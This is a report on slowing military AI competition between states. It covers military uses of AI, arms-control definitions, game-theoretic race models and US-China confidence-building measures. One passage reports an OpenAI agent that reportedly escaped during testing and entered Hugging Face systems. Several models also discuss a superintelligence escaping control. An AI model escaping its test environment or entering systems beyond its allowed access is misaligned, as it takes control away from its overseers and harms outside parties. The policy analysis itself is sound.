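# Slowing or pausing military AI competition between states: the options and how they are judged

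## Military AI competition and the ways it could be slowed

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces develop, buy or use. It includes office software that drafts contracts, programs that pick out vehicles in satellite images, systems that propose targets to a commander, and weapons that find and strike a target without a human steering them. The United States, China, Russia and some smaller powers are building such systems into their forces, and each worries about falling behind its rivals. Some governments, researchers and campaigners want states to slow this competition through talks, treaties or an agreed halt to developing the most capable models, while others think slowing down would be more dangerous than continuing.

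### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI supports decisions that people still make. The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. Stanley was praising the system, and his figure does not show how many of those strikes more aircraft and munitions would have made possible without Maven.

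An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Russia appears to have used one on July 6, 2026, when drones hit a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the strike. The Molniya drones carried cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antenna through which an operator could have steered them. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a gas station, and that the drone then picks a target it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. This evidence comes from one side in the war. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ukraine is testing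 its own AI target selection in Crimea. So far, both armies have used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies build most of them, and a law firm and an army can use the same model. The Pentagon offers its staff military versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on a platform called GenAI.mil. The platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million by the end of August 2026, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff use it mostly for paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that commercial frontier models also run on classified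 networks and inside the targeting system Maven.

Who counts as a main competitor depends on the kind of AI. The main competitors in frontier models are the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) follows Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison in treating these two as the only AI superpowers. More states compete in battlefield systems. Peter Quaranto, a policy fellow at the University of Notre Dame, notes in an essay for its Kroc Institute that Israel has used AI to find targets for airstrikes in Gaza, that Russia and Ukraine reportedly use it to guide drone swarms, and that China has shown four-legged robots that fire weapons. The largest militaries are also adding AI to their command systems. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the US plan to link sensors and commanders across all its services includes the communications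 that control nuclear weapons.

### What the word "race" runs together

Officials and newspapers call all of this an AI arms race. The phrase lumps together activities with different causes and different remedies.

Armed forces buy and field AI systems because they are useful, as they did with radios and computers, and would do some of this even without a rival. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which the winner is whichever organisation learns to use the technology. Scharre estimates that AI takes about 1% of the US defence budget, too small a share to suggest an all-out build-up. Adoption is also hard. One US official told Vincent that, with a commercial model at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what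 took four hours on government systems.

Companies advance frontier AI to gain revenue and market share. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that the leading companies are not building weapons. There is little agreement on which statistics would show that a country is ahead. CEPA lists deployed military systems, research spending, manufacturing capacity and business adoption as candidates, but warns that choosing among them selectively can support almost any story.

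States also build up military AI because their rivals do. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes a clear case, Ukraine's push for battlefield AI to counter Russia. By the traditional definition, an arms race requires each rival to build up in response to the other. Scharre therefore argued in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was real and risky but was not an arms race. Since then, the war in Ukraine has brought Russia and Ukraine much closer to meeting that definition. The term still fits the United States and China poorly, although leaders who believe they are in a race may start to act as if they were. Scharre worried that this belief would lead states to cut corners on testing.

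The distinction matters because a measure that slows one kind of competition may not slow another. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not affect the contest between AI companies, and a halt to frontier training would not stop Maven from spreading to more headquarters. Reassuring a rival slows its programme only to the extent that fear of one's own forces drives it.

### Arms control, confidence-building, restraint and pause

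The most widely used definition of arms control comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who published it in 1961. Michael Krepon compared it with other early definitions in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Schelling and Halperin observed that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. They defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to serve those interests by limiting the weapons they develop, hold, deploy or use. Schelling added in *The Future of Arms Control* that it need not lower the level of armament. Donald Brennan, who edited another founding volume of the same period, held that controls should remove more danger than they introduce, a test that applies to every proposal for controlling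 military AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), Lamberth and Scharre count non-binding instruments and tacit understandings as arms control, along with treaties, and they consider arms control successful only if it restrains what states do.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Examples include a hotline between two defence ministries and advance notice of a test. Fujimoto and Benz likewise distinguish these measures, which work through transparency and cooperation, from arms control, which works through agreed limits and reductions.

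Restraint is a state's decision not to develop, deploy or exploit a capability it could have. A state may hold back alone or in return for the same from a rival. Holding back alone is not arms control, because arms control is a relationship between states. The reference article *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, but allows that one state may disarm a little in the hope of drawing a response.

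A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary, agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development. Most proposed pauses would apply to frontier AI, so they would bind civilian laboratories as well as armies.

### The options by what they limit

| What the option limits | Main forms | Intended effect | Needs the rival's agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Dialogue, hotlines, notification of tests, voluntary pledges | Each side reads the other's systems and intentions more accurately; nobody gives up a capability | Yes, but a broken promise costs little |
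| Particular uses | Treaty limits on autonomous weapons; a rule that humans decide on nuclear use | States keep the technology and forgo its most dangerous applications | Yes |
| Inputs | Agreed caps on compute: the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models | A ceiling on the scale of what anyone can build | Yes |
| Development itself | A pause on frontier AI | Time for safety research and negotiation before more capable models exist | Yes, from every state able to build them |
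| A rival's access | Export controls on chips; threats to sabotage a rival's project | The rival slows down while the state that acts need not | No |

Unilateral reassurance has no separate row because a state can forgo a use, cap its own compute or halt a project by itself, then wait to see whether its rival follows. Export controls and threats fit poorly with the other options in the table because a state that uses them slows its rival by competing harder. Fujimoto and Benz nevertheless cite Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to sabotage any rival that tries to achieve AI dominance, as a prominent example of AI arms control. Under Schelling and Halperin's definition, the proposal is deterrence rather than arms control unless the rivals agree on the rules.

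### How AI differs from ships and missiles

Classic arms control includes limits on the number of weapons, which the table lacks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships, and the Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles and warheads. Nobody has a good proposal for limiting the number of AIs, and the reasons for this affect all the options above.

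AI is a general-purpose technology. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which improve many other things across an economy, including weapons. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that a ban on a specific use may be feasible. Negotiators therefore have to define the banned use clearly enough for soldiers to follow the ban.

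Military AI is software, which its owners can copy at almost no cost and change overnight. A battleship, by contrast, took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. After falling out with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers' models within months, and by September 2026 it had shifted about 90% of its classified work, Vincent reported. A drone that already carries a camera and a small computer could switch from human to machine target selection with a new program and no visible change to the airframe. The speed of these changes also makes diplomacy harder. Nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may have changed before a negotiation about it ends.

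Compute is the exception, which is why the table has a row for inputs. Unlike code, the large data centres needed to train the most capable models are physical, and they are expensive and few. Even the Pentagon is short of compute. James Mazol, its deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, called compute "one of our biggest challenges", Harper reported, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres.

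Private firms lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A state that signed an agreement on frontier models would therefore be making promises about the behaviour of companies that have their own investors and customers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the close ties of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with the US armed forces, using records that The Intercept sued to obtain. A firm also cannot easily restrain its own government. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that restricted the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon demanded that the models be available for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply chain risk and turned to its competitors. The two sides took the dispute to court.

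Finally, civilian and military versions of AI look alike, whereas intermediate-range missiles have no civilian equivalent. The Pentagon advertises its edition of ChatGPT as a familiar commercial product inside a secure environment, and the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones was an ordinary Nvidia part. Nvidia does not sell that part in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, noted that it is available there through resale markets. This resemblance makes it hard to deny a rival the technology and equally hard to tell from outside whether the rival is keeping a promise.

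### Why slow down, and why refuse

People who want to slow military AI fear that war will become too fast for humans to control, that militaries will field systems they have not tested properly, and that a machine's error in a crisis will start or widen a war. They also argue that an open-ended competition costs a great deal and may leave every side less safe. Opponents of slowing down answer that a rival will not stop, and that the side that holds back will have to live under the other's terms. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that if America pauses, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who announced an "AI-first" military strategy in January 2026, arguing that "speed wins". Hegseth accepts that speed carries risks but judges the risks of slowness to be greater. Quaranto writes that more than 120 countries support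 the goal of a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that a small group of powerful states, including the United States and mostly made up of countries heavily invested in such weapons, considers even discussing one premature or unnecessary.

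## Why rivals race even when both would prefer restraint

Officials who refuse to slow down usually argue that the rival will not stop. If two governments both reason this way and race, both can end up worse off than if neither had raced, even though neither made a mistake. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this happens and what would have to change for restraint to hold.

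### One game with numbers

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race for some military AI capability or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, with higher numbers being better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, and each ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises and better knowledge of the rival's intentions do not solve the problem, because A would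 race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic games, includes a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons. A defence minister and a rival each choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment. The minister does best by accelerating alone and worst by respecting the limits while the rival's drone swarms pull ahead. The scenario is an illustration rather than evidence, because the researchers had a language model write it to fit a prisoner's dilemma. They also sorted a catalogue of AI risks into six standard games, and each risk that involved several actors fitted three of the games on average. Which game the states are playing depends on how they rank the outcomes, and a verbal description of a danger rarely settles this.

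### A loss that both sides share

Racing may create dangers for both states even if only one races, such as an accidental war or an AI system that nobody can control. If this shared danger lowers each state's payoff by d whenever at least one races, a lone racer now gets 4 − d, its restrained rival gets 1 − d, and two racers get 2 − d each. Each state still gets 3 if neither races.

Once d exceeds 1, A does better by holding back if its rival holds back, because it gets 3 instead of 4 − d. If the rival races, A still does better by racing, because it suffers d either way and 2 − d is more than 1 − d. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

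The value of d also determines how confident A must be that B will hold back. Compared with racing, A gains d − 1 by holding back if B does the same, and loses 1 if B races. Holding back is therefore the better choice when the probability of B's restraint is above 1/d. That threshold is 80% when d is 1.25 and 25% when d is 4.

Two racers may also create more danger than one, for instance because each cuts testing to keep up with the other. The model can include this danger as a further loss, e, to each state when both race. If e exceeds 1, a state does better to hold back when its rival races. If d also exceeds 1, restraint is best whatever the rival does, and neither state needs a treaty. If e is above 1 but d is below it, the game is chicken, in which each state wants to race only if the other holds back, so each tries to commit to racing first.

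*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, derives the threshold for d from quantities that a government could try to estimate. In its model, one of two states is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first state to develop it receives A and the other receives B. Two states moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a cautious state facing an accelerating one has a chance x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a state's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A − B is 8 and x is 0.25, for example, the gain is 2. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost of acceleration, and in a trust game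 if it is smaller. The model leaves out the extra loss e, though Abraham, Kavner and Moon acknowledge that adding it would change the game.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, gives the threshold as a probability. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a state should prefer mutual restraint to building alone once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't change this threshold, as the post points out, but it does change how much a state needs to trust its rival. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% and catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. In the post's model, a state that considers losing as bad as winning is good should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. A state that considers losing as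 bad as catastrophe has to be at least 80% sure. Vice President Vance's fear of Americans living under Chinese AI is therefore compatible with a trust game, but it makes mutual restraint much harder to reach.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has to be a trust game, in which each state does best if both hold back. They start from a premise held by those who want to race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals have reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also endanger its owner if it escaped control. Even if it did not escape, the few people commanding it could override their own country's institutions. They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual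 restraint, 2 for a lone racer, 0 for its rival and 1 each for mutual racing. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees even a 12% chance that its rival will do the same, which supports their view that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice.

The low figure comes from the payoffs they chose, and another of their examples is less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of its own, it will build, although it would prefer that nobody did. It would hold back only if it believed the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

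### Repetition and the speed of detection

States rarely make such a choice only once. They revise budgets and programmes every year, so a state that cheats this year can expect retaliation later. A repeated version of the original game, with no shared loss, shows when the threat of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. In this version, each state holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races in every later round.

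Future payoffs count for less than present ones, either because governments are impatient or because the game might end first. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff one round away is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff today. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheater gets 4 instead of 3 in each of those rounds and 2 instead of 3 in every later round. After discounting these gains and losses, cheating does not pay if the discount factor raised to the power k is at least 1/2.

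With a discount factor of 0.9, the weight on future payoffs falls to 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven. Deterrence requires a weight of at least 0.5, so cheating must be detected within six rounds. If a round is a month, the other side has six months to notice. With a discount factor of 0.8 it has three rounds, and with 0.5 only one. Heavier retaliation allows more time for detection. If the race that followed discovery left the cheater with 0 per round instead of 2, a discount factor of 0.9 would allow 13 rounds. But no threat deters a state that expects to stay hidden long enough. Detection speed is therefore central to any agreement on military AI, because software can change quickly and with little outward sign. Whether inspectors could be fast enough depends on the method of verification.

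The calculation also assumes that there is always a later round in which to retaliate. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. AGI could act as a last round. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, considers arms control unstable for this reason. He thinks breakout is too easy and that a state months behind on AGI might stay behind permanently. If so, the response window would be shorter than the time it takes to detect the breakout.

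Abraham and colleagues model this case by letting AGI arrive at random in any round, with both states earning ordinary returns from AI until then. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, those returns matter more, and cooperation can last provided both states earn more before it arrives by being cautious than by both accelerating. If AGI seems imminent, the returns hardly matter, and cooperation again depends on whether the shared loss from acceleration exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone. If the gain is larger than the loss, an agreement is easiest to keep while AGI still looks distant. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

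Rewards can also keep rivals in an agreement. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition published by the research group GovAI, describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

### The security dilemma

In the games so far, a state races because it gains by racing. It may also arm purely out of fear. The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes its rival less safe. The rival responds, and both end up more heavily armed and no more secure.

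Jervis identified two conditions that make the dilemma worse. The first is an advantage for the attacker. If striking first brings a large benefit, even a peaceful state needs forces that can strike quickly, and waiting to learn the rival's intentions becomes dangerous. In the worked game, this lowers the payoff of 1 for the state that holds back alone. The second is that offensive and defensive systems look alike. Buying only fortifications shows that a government means to stay at home, but tanks can be used for attack or defence, so a rival has to guess why a government bought them. The rival's confidence may then fall below the level that a trust game requires. Where defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, a state can protect itself without alarming its rivals.

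Most military AI looks the same whether it is meant for attack or defence. Software that finds vehicles in satellite images can help to stop an invasion or to launch one. Whether AI also favours the attacker is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, review warnings that advanced AI could help states design biological weapons or find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. But they add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two rival governments may each conclude that they would win.

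In a simple model, a state's utility is its own capability minus w times its rival's, where w measures how much the rival's strength bothers it. One more unit of capability is worth 1 to the state whatever the rival has, so if building costs nothing, each state always wants more. When both add a unit, each state's utility changes by 1 − w. If w is below 1, both are better off growing together. If w is exactly 1, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement can benefit both. If w is above 1, joint growth harms both, and they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Building costs lower this threshold. If building a unit uses up half of its value, joint growth harms both once w passes 0.5.

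The rivals that worry most about each other therefore gain the most from mutual limits and lose the most if only one of them holds back. The formula also explains why export controls and sabotage are attractive, since setting the rival back by one unit is worth w units of one's own progress. For the same reason, a state may refuse a deal that would strengthen both sides. If w is 0.8, it turns down an exchange that brings it 3 units and its rival 4, because the rival's gain counts as a loss of 3.2 units (0.8 times 4).

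### Models in which speed costs safety

The games above treat the danger of racing as fixed. In a second family of models, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. In the original version, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A parameter called enmity, which resembles w, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

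In this model, more enmity always raises the risk of disaster, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, more information about capabilities raises it too. For two teams at full enmity whose capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the calculated risk is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader who can see that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

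Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and this changes the finding about openness. Two states that can see each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they find they are close. Openness makes the race safer than secrecy does unless small leads are very likely to decide it. In the paper's plotted example, openness becomes the more dangerous of the two once giving up a tenth of its safety raises a state's chance of winning against an equal rival from 50% to about 65%.

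Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a large missile force without proving that it existed. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead in satellites when it publicly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik in 1957, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to match the model's predictions, so the cases don't test it, but they suggest that disclosure can either calm or alarm a rival, depending on how close the race is. The relationship between the rivals also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another GovAI model, a state that is behind does not deploy a risky technology before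 catching up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or that it is not very capable.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this approach to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Each of two states either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15% risk if that state wins. The results depend on four variables:

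- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which in the equations makes the winner harder to predict

For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds for the cost of catastrophe.

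| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pausing is the best reply to a pause above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Advantage 1, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Advantage 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race when the cost is below both thresholds, a world called Preemption. In Trust, the cost is between the thresholds, and each state pauses if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, the cost is above both, and each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead, and in it the leader pauses while the laggard races. For example, if the leader would win 88% of the time with both pausing, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1, then the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once the cost passes 1.4. The laggard keeps racing against a paused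 leader until the cost reaches 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38%.

The 15% figure is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, while median forecasts of human extinction were around 5%. If racing carries a 5% risk instead, the thresholds in the first row become 2.9 and 5.2. The range in which trust could produce a pause shrinks from both ends because the model ties the speed a racer gains to the safety it gives up. The definition of "pause" matters even more. In the equations, one of two pausing states still wins the race, but does so safely. The model therefore fits very careful development better than a halt, and it makes pausing look more attractive than a halt would be to a state that wants the prize.

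### Which assumptions fit which kind of AI

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Two is a reasonable number for frontier AI, but the assumption of a single decision-maker is doubtful. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer the pace of development, which private companies now largely set. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. The assumption is more plausible for battlefield systems, because armed forces answer to governments, but there are many more competitors. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk of disaster in the example above from zero to 60%, given full enmity and no team knowing any team's capability.

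In the models, both states usually know the true payoffs. Armies and their enemies learn something about fielded weapons from seeing them used. Nobody has such experience of superintelligence, so two governments could easily disagree about its dangers. Suppose that in the worked game, A estimates the shared loss at 0.5 and B estimates it at 3. B would hold back if it trusted A to do the same, but A prefers to race whatever B does. If B knows A's estimate, it races too, so persuading only one government of the danger is not enough to prevent a race.

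A race that ends when one side wins is plausible only for superintelligence, and even there analysts dispute how decisive the lead would be. Competition in drones, targeting software and command systems has no such end point. Armies copy each other's successes and adapt, so a repeated game describes fielded systems better than a one-shot race does. This is mildly encouraging for arms control, since a state that detects cheating can usually still respond.

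Most harm from fielded systems does not fall on both rivals equally. Moscow, for example, did not share the loss from the Zaporizhzhia strike. With so little shared harm, states remain in a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint has to depend on detection and retaliation, or on some other disadvantage to the state that races. AI in nuclear command is the main exception, because a mistaken launch could destroy both sides. Even there, Rendall and colleagues observe, automated launch decisions might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

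The shared loss from superintelligence could be enormous, but it affects leaders' decisions only if they believe it could happen. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful (Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers). They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they see concrete evidence. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and they find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intend. A leader who believes that winning would bring a great advantage, but doesn't believe in the danger, is in a prisoner's dilemma however large the risk actually is.

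Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has itself allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. In a trust game, this can happen even if the technology and both sides' preferences stay the same, because a state that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

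## Dialogue, notification and voluntary pledges

In a trust game, a state may start racing only because it has misjudged its rival. Confidence-building measures aim to correct such misjudgements without limiting anyone's weapons. Rivals accept these measures more readily than other forms of cooperation, and they make up most of what the United States and China agreed about AI in 2026.

### From an ambiguous event to a changed belief

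When a state notices an incident that could be either an accident or a hostile act, it contacts the other state through a channel the two set up beforehand, and the other state explains what happened. If the explanation is convincing, the first state changes its mind about the other's intentions and calls off any response it was preparing.

AI can cause events of this kind. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and entered systems run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the agent had entered a Chinese arms manufacturer's network instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the US government had ordered an attack.

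A channel for explaining incidents is more useful the harder the explanations are to fake. Suppose state A is 70% confident that state B is restrained, and holds back only while its confidence is above 50%, as in the trust game with a shared loss of 2. A then detects an intrusion that is three times as likely to come from a hostile B as from a restrained one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, A's confidence drops to 44%, and it prepares to respond. B now explains that a test went wrong and supplies server logs. If a restrained B is three times as likely as a hostile B to offer such an explanation, A's confidence returns to 70%. If a hostile B would be just as likely to offer it, A learns nothing and its confidence stays at 44%.

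Even a perfect communication channel does not change each state's capability, its pace of development or the balance of power. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the channel does not slow it, though it may still prevent a war that neither side wants.

### The hotline and the naval rules

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a crucial message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and were less likely to be mistranslated. Operators tested the link every hour.

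Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, and it made their intentions clearer, including hostile ones. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the scene, which Moscow could have mistaken for an intervention on Israel's side. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action unless Israel halted its operations in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

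The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with the more routine danger of American and Soviet warships shadowing each other closely. In 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each side gave several days' warning of exercises that could endanger shipping. Naval officers met every year to review the incidents since the last meeting.

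Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the navies kept talking even when relations between the two countries were much worse. But the Soviet fleet kept growing, because the agreement did not limit it. The rules also could not stop a collision that one side wanted. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

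China and the United States have had a weaker counterpart, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, since 1998. It provides for regular meetings but did little to help when a Chinese fighter and a US surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, blames the difficult diplomacy that followed on the lack of mechanisms for exchanging information and managing such incidents. Since the agreement was already in place, an annual forum was evidently no substitute for an emergency line that someone would answer. The meetings continue, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reported that officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

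### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

China-US Focus reported that the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no decisions or joint statement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to stabilize the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser at the time of the talks, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

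Six months later, in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision to launch, so both states can still use AI to analyse warning data or prepare options for a leader. News reports often describe it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

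The dialogue lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office and revived in May 2026. After a summit in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, The Standard reported. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Those controls had been the dominant subject in Geneva.

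China accepted within a week. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work has a separate forum, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, as Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reported.

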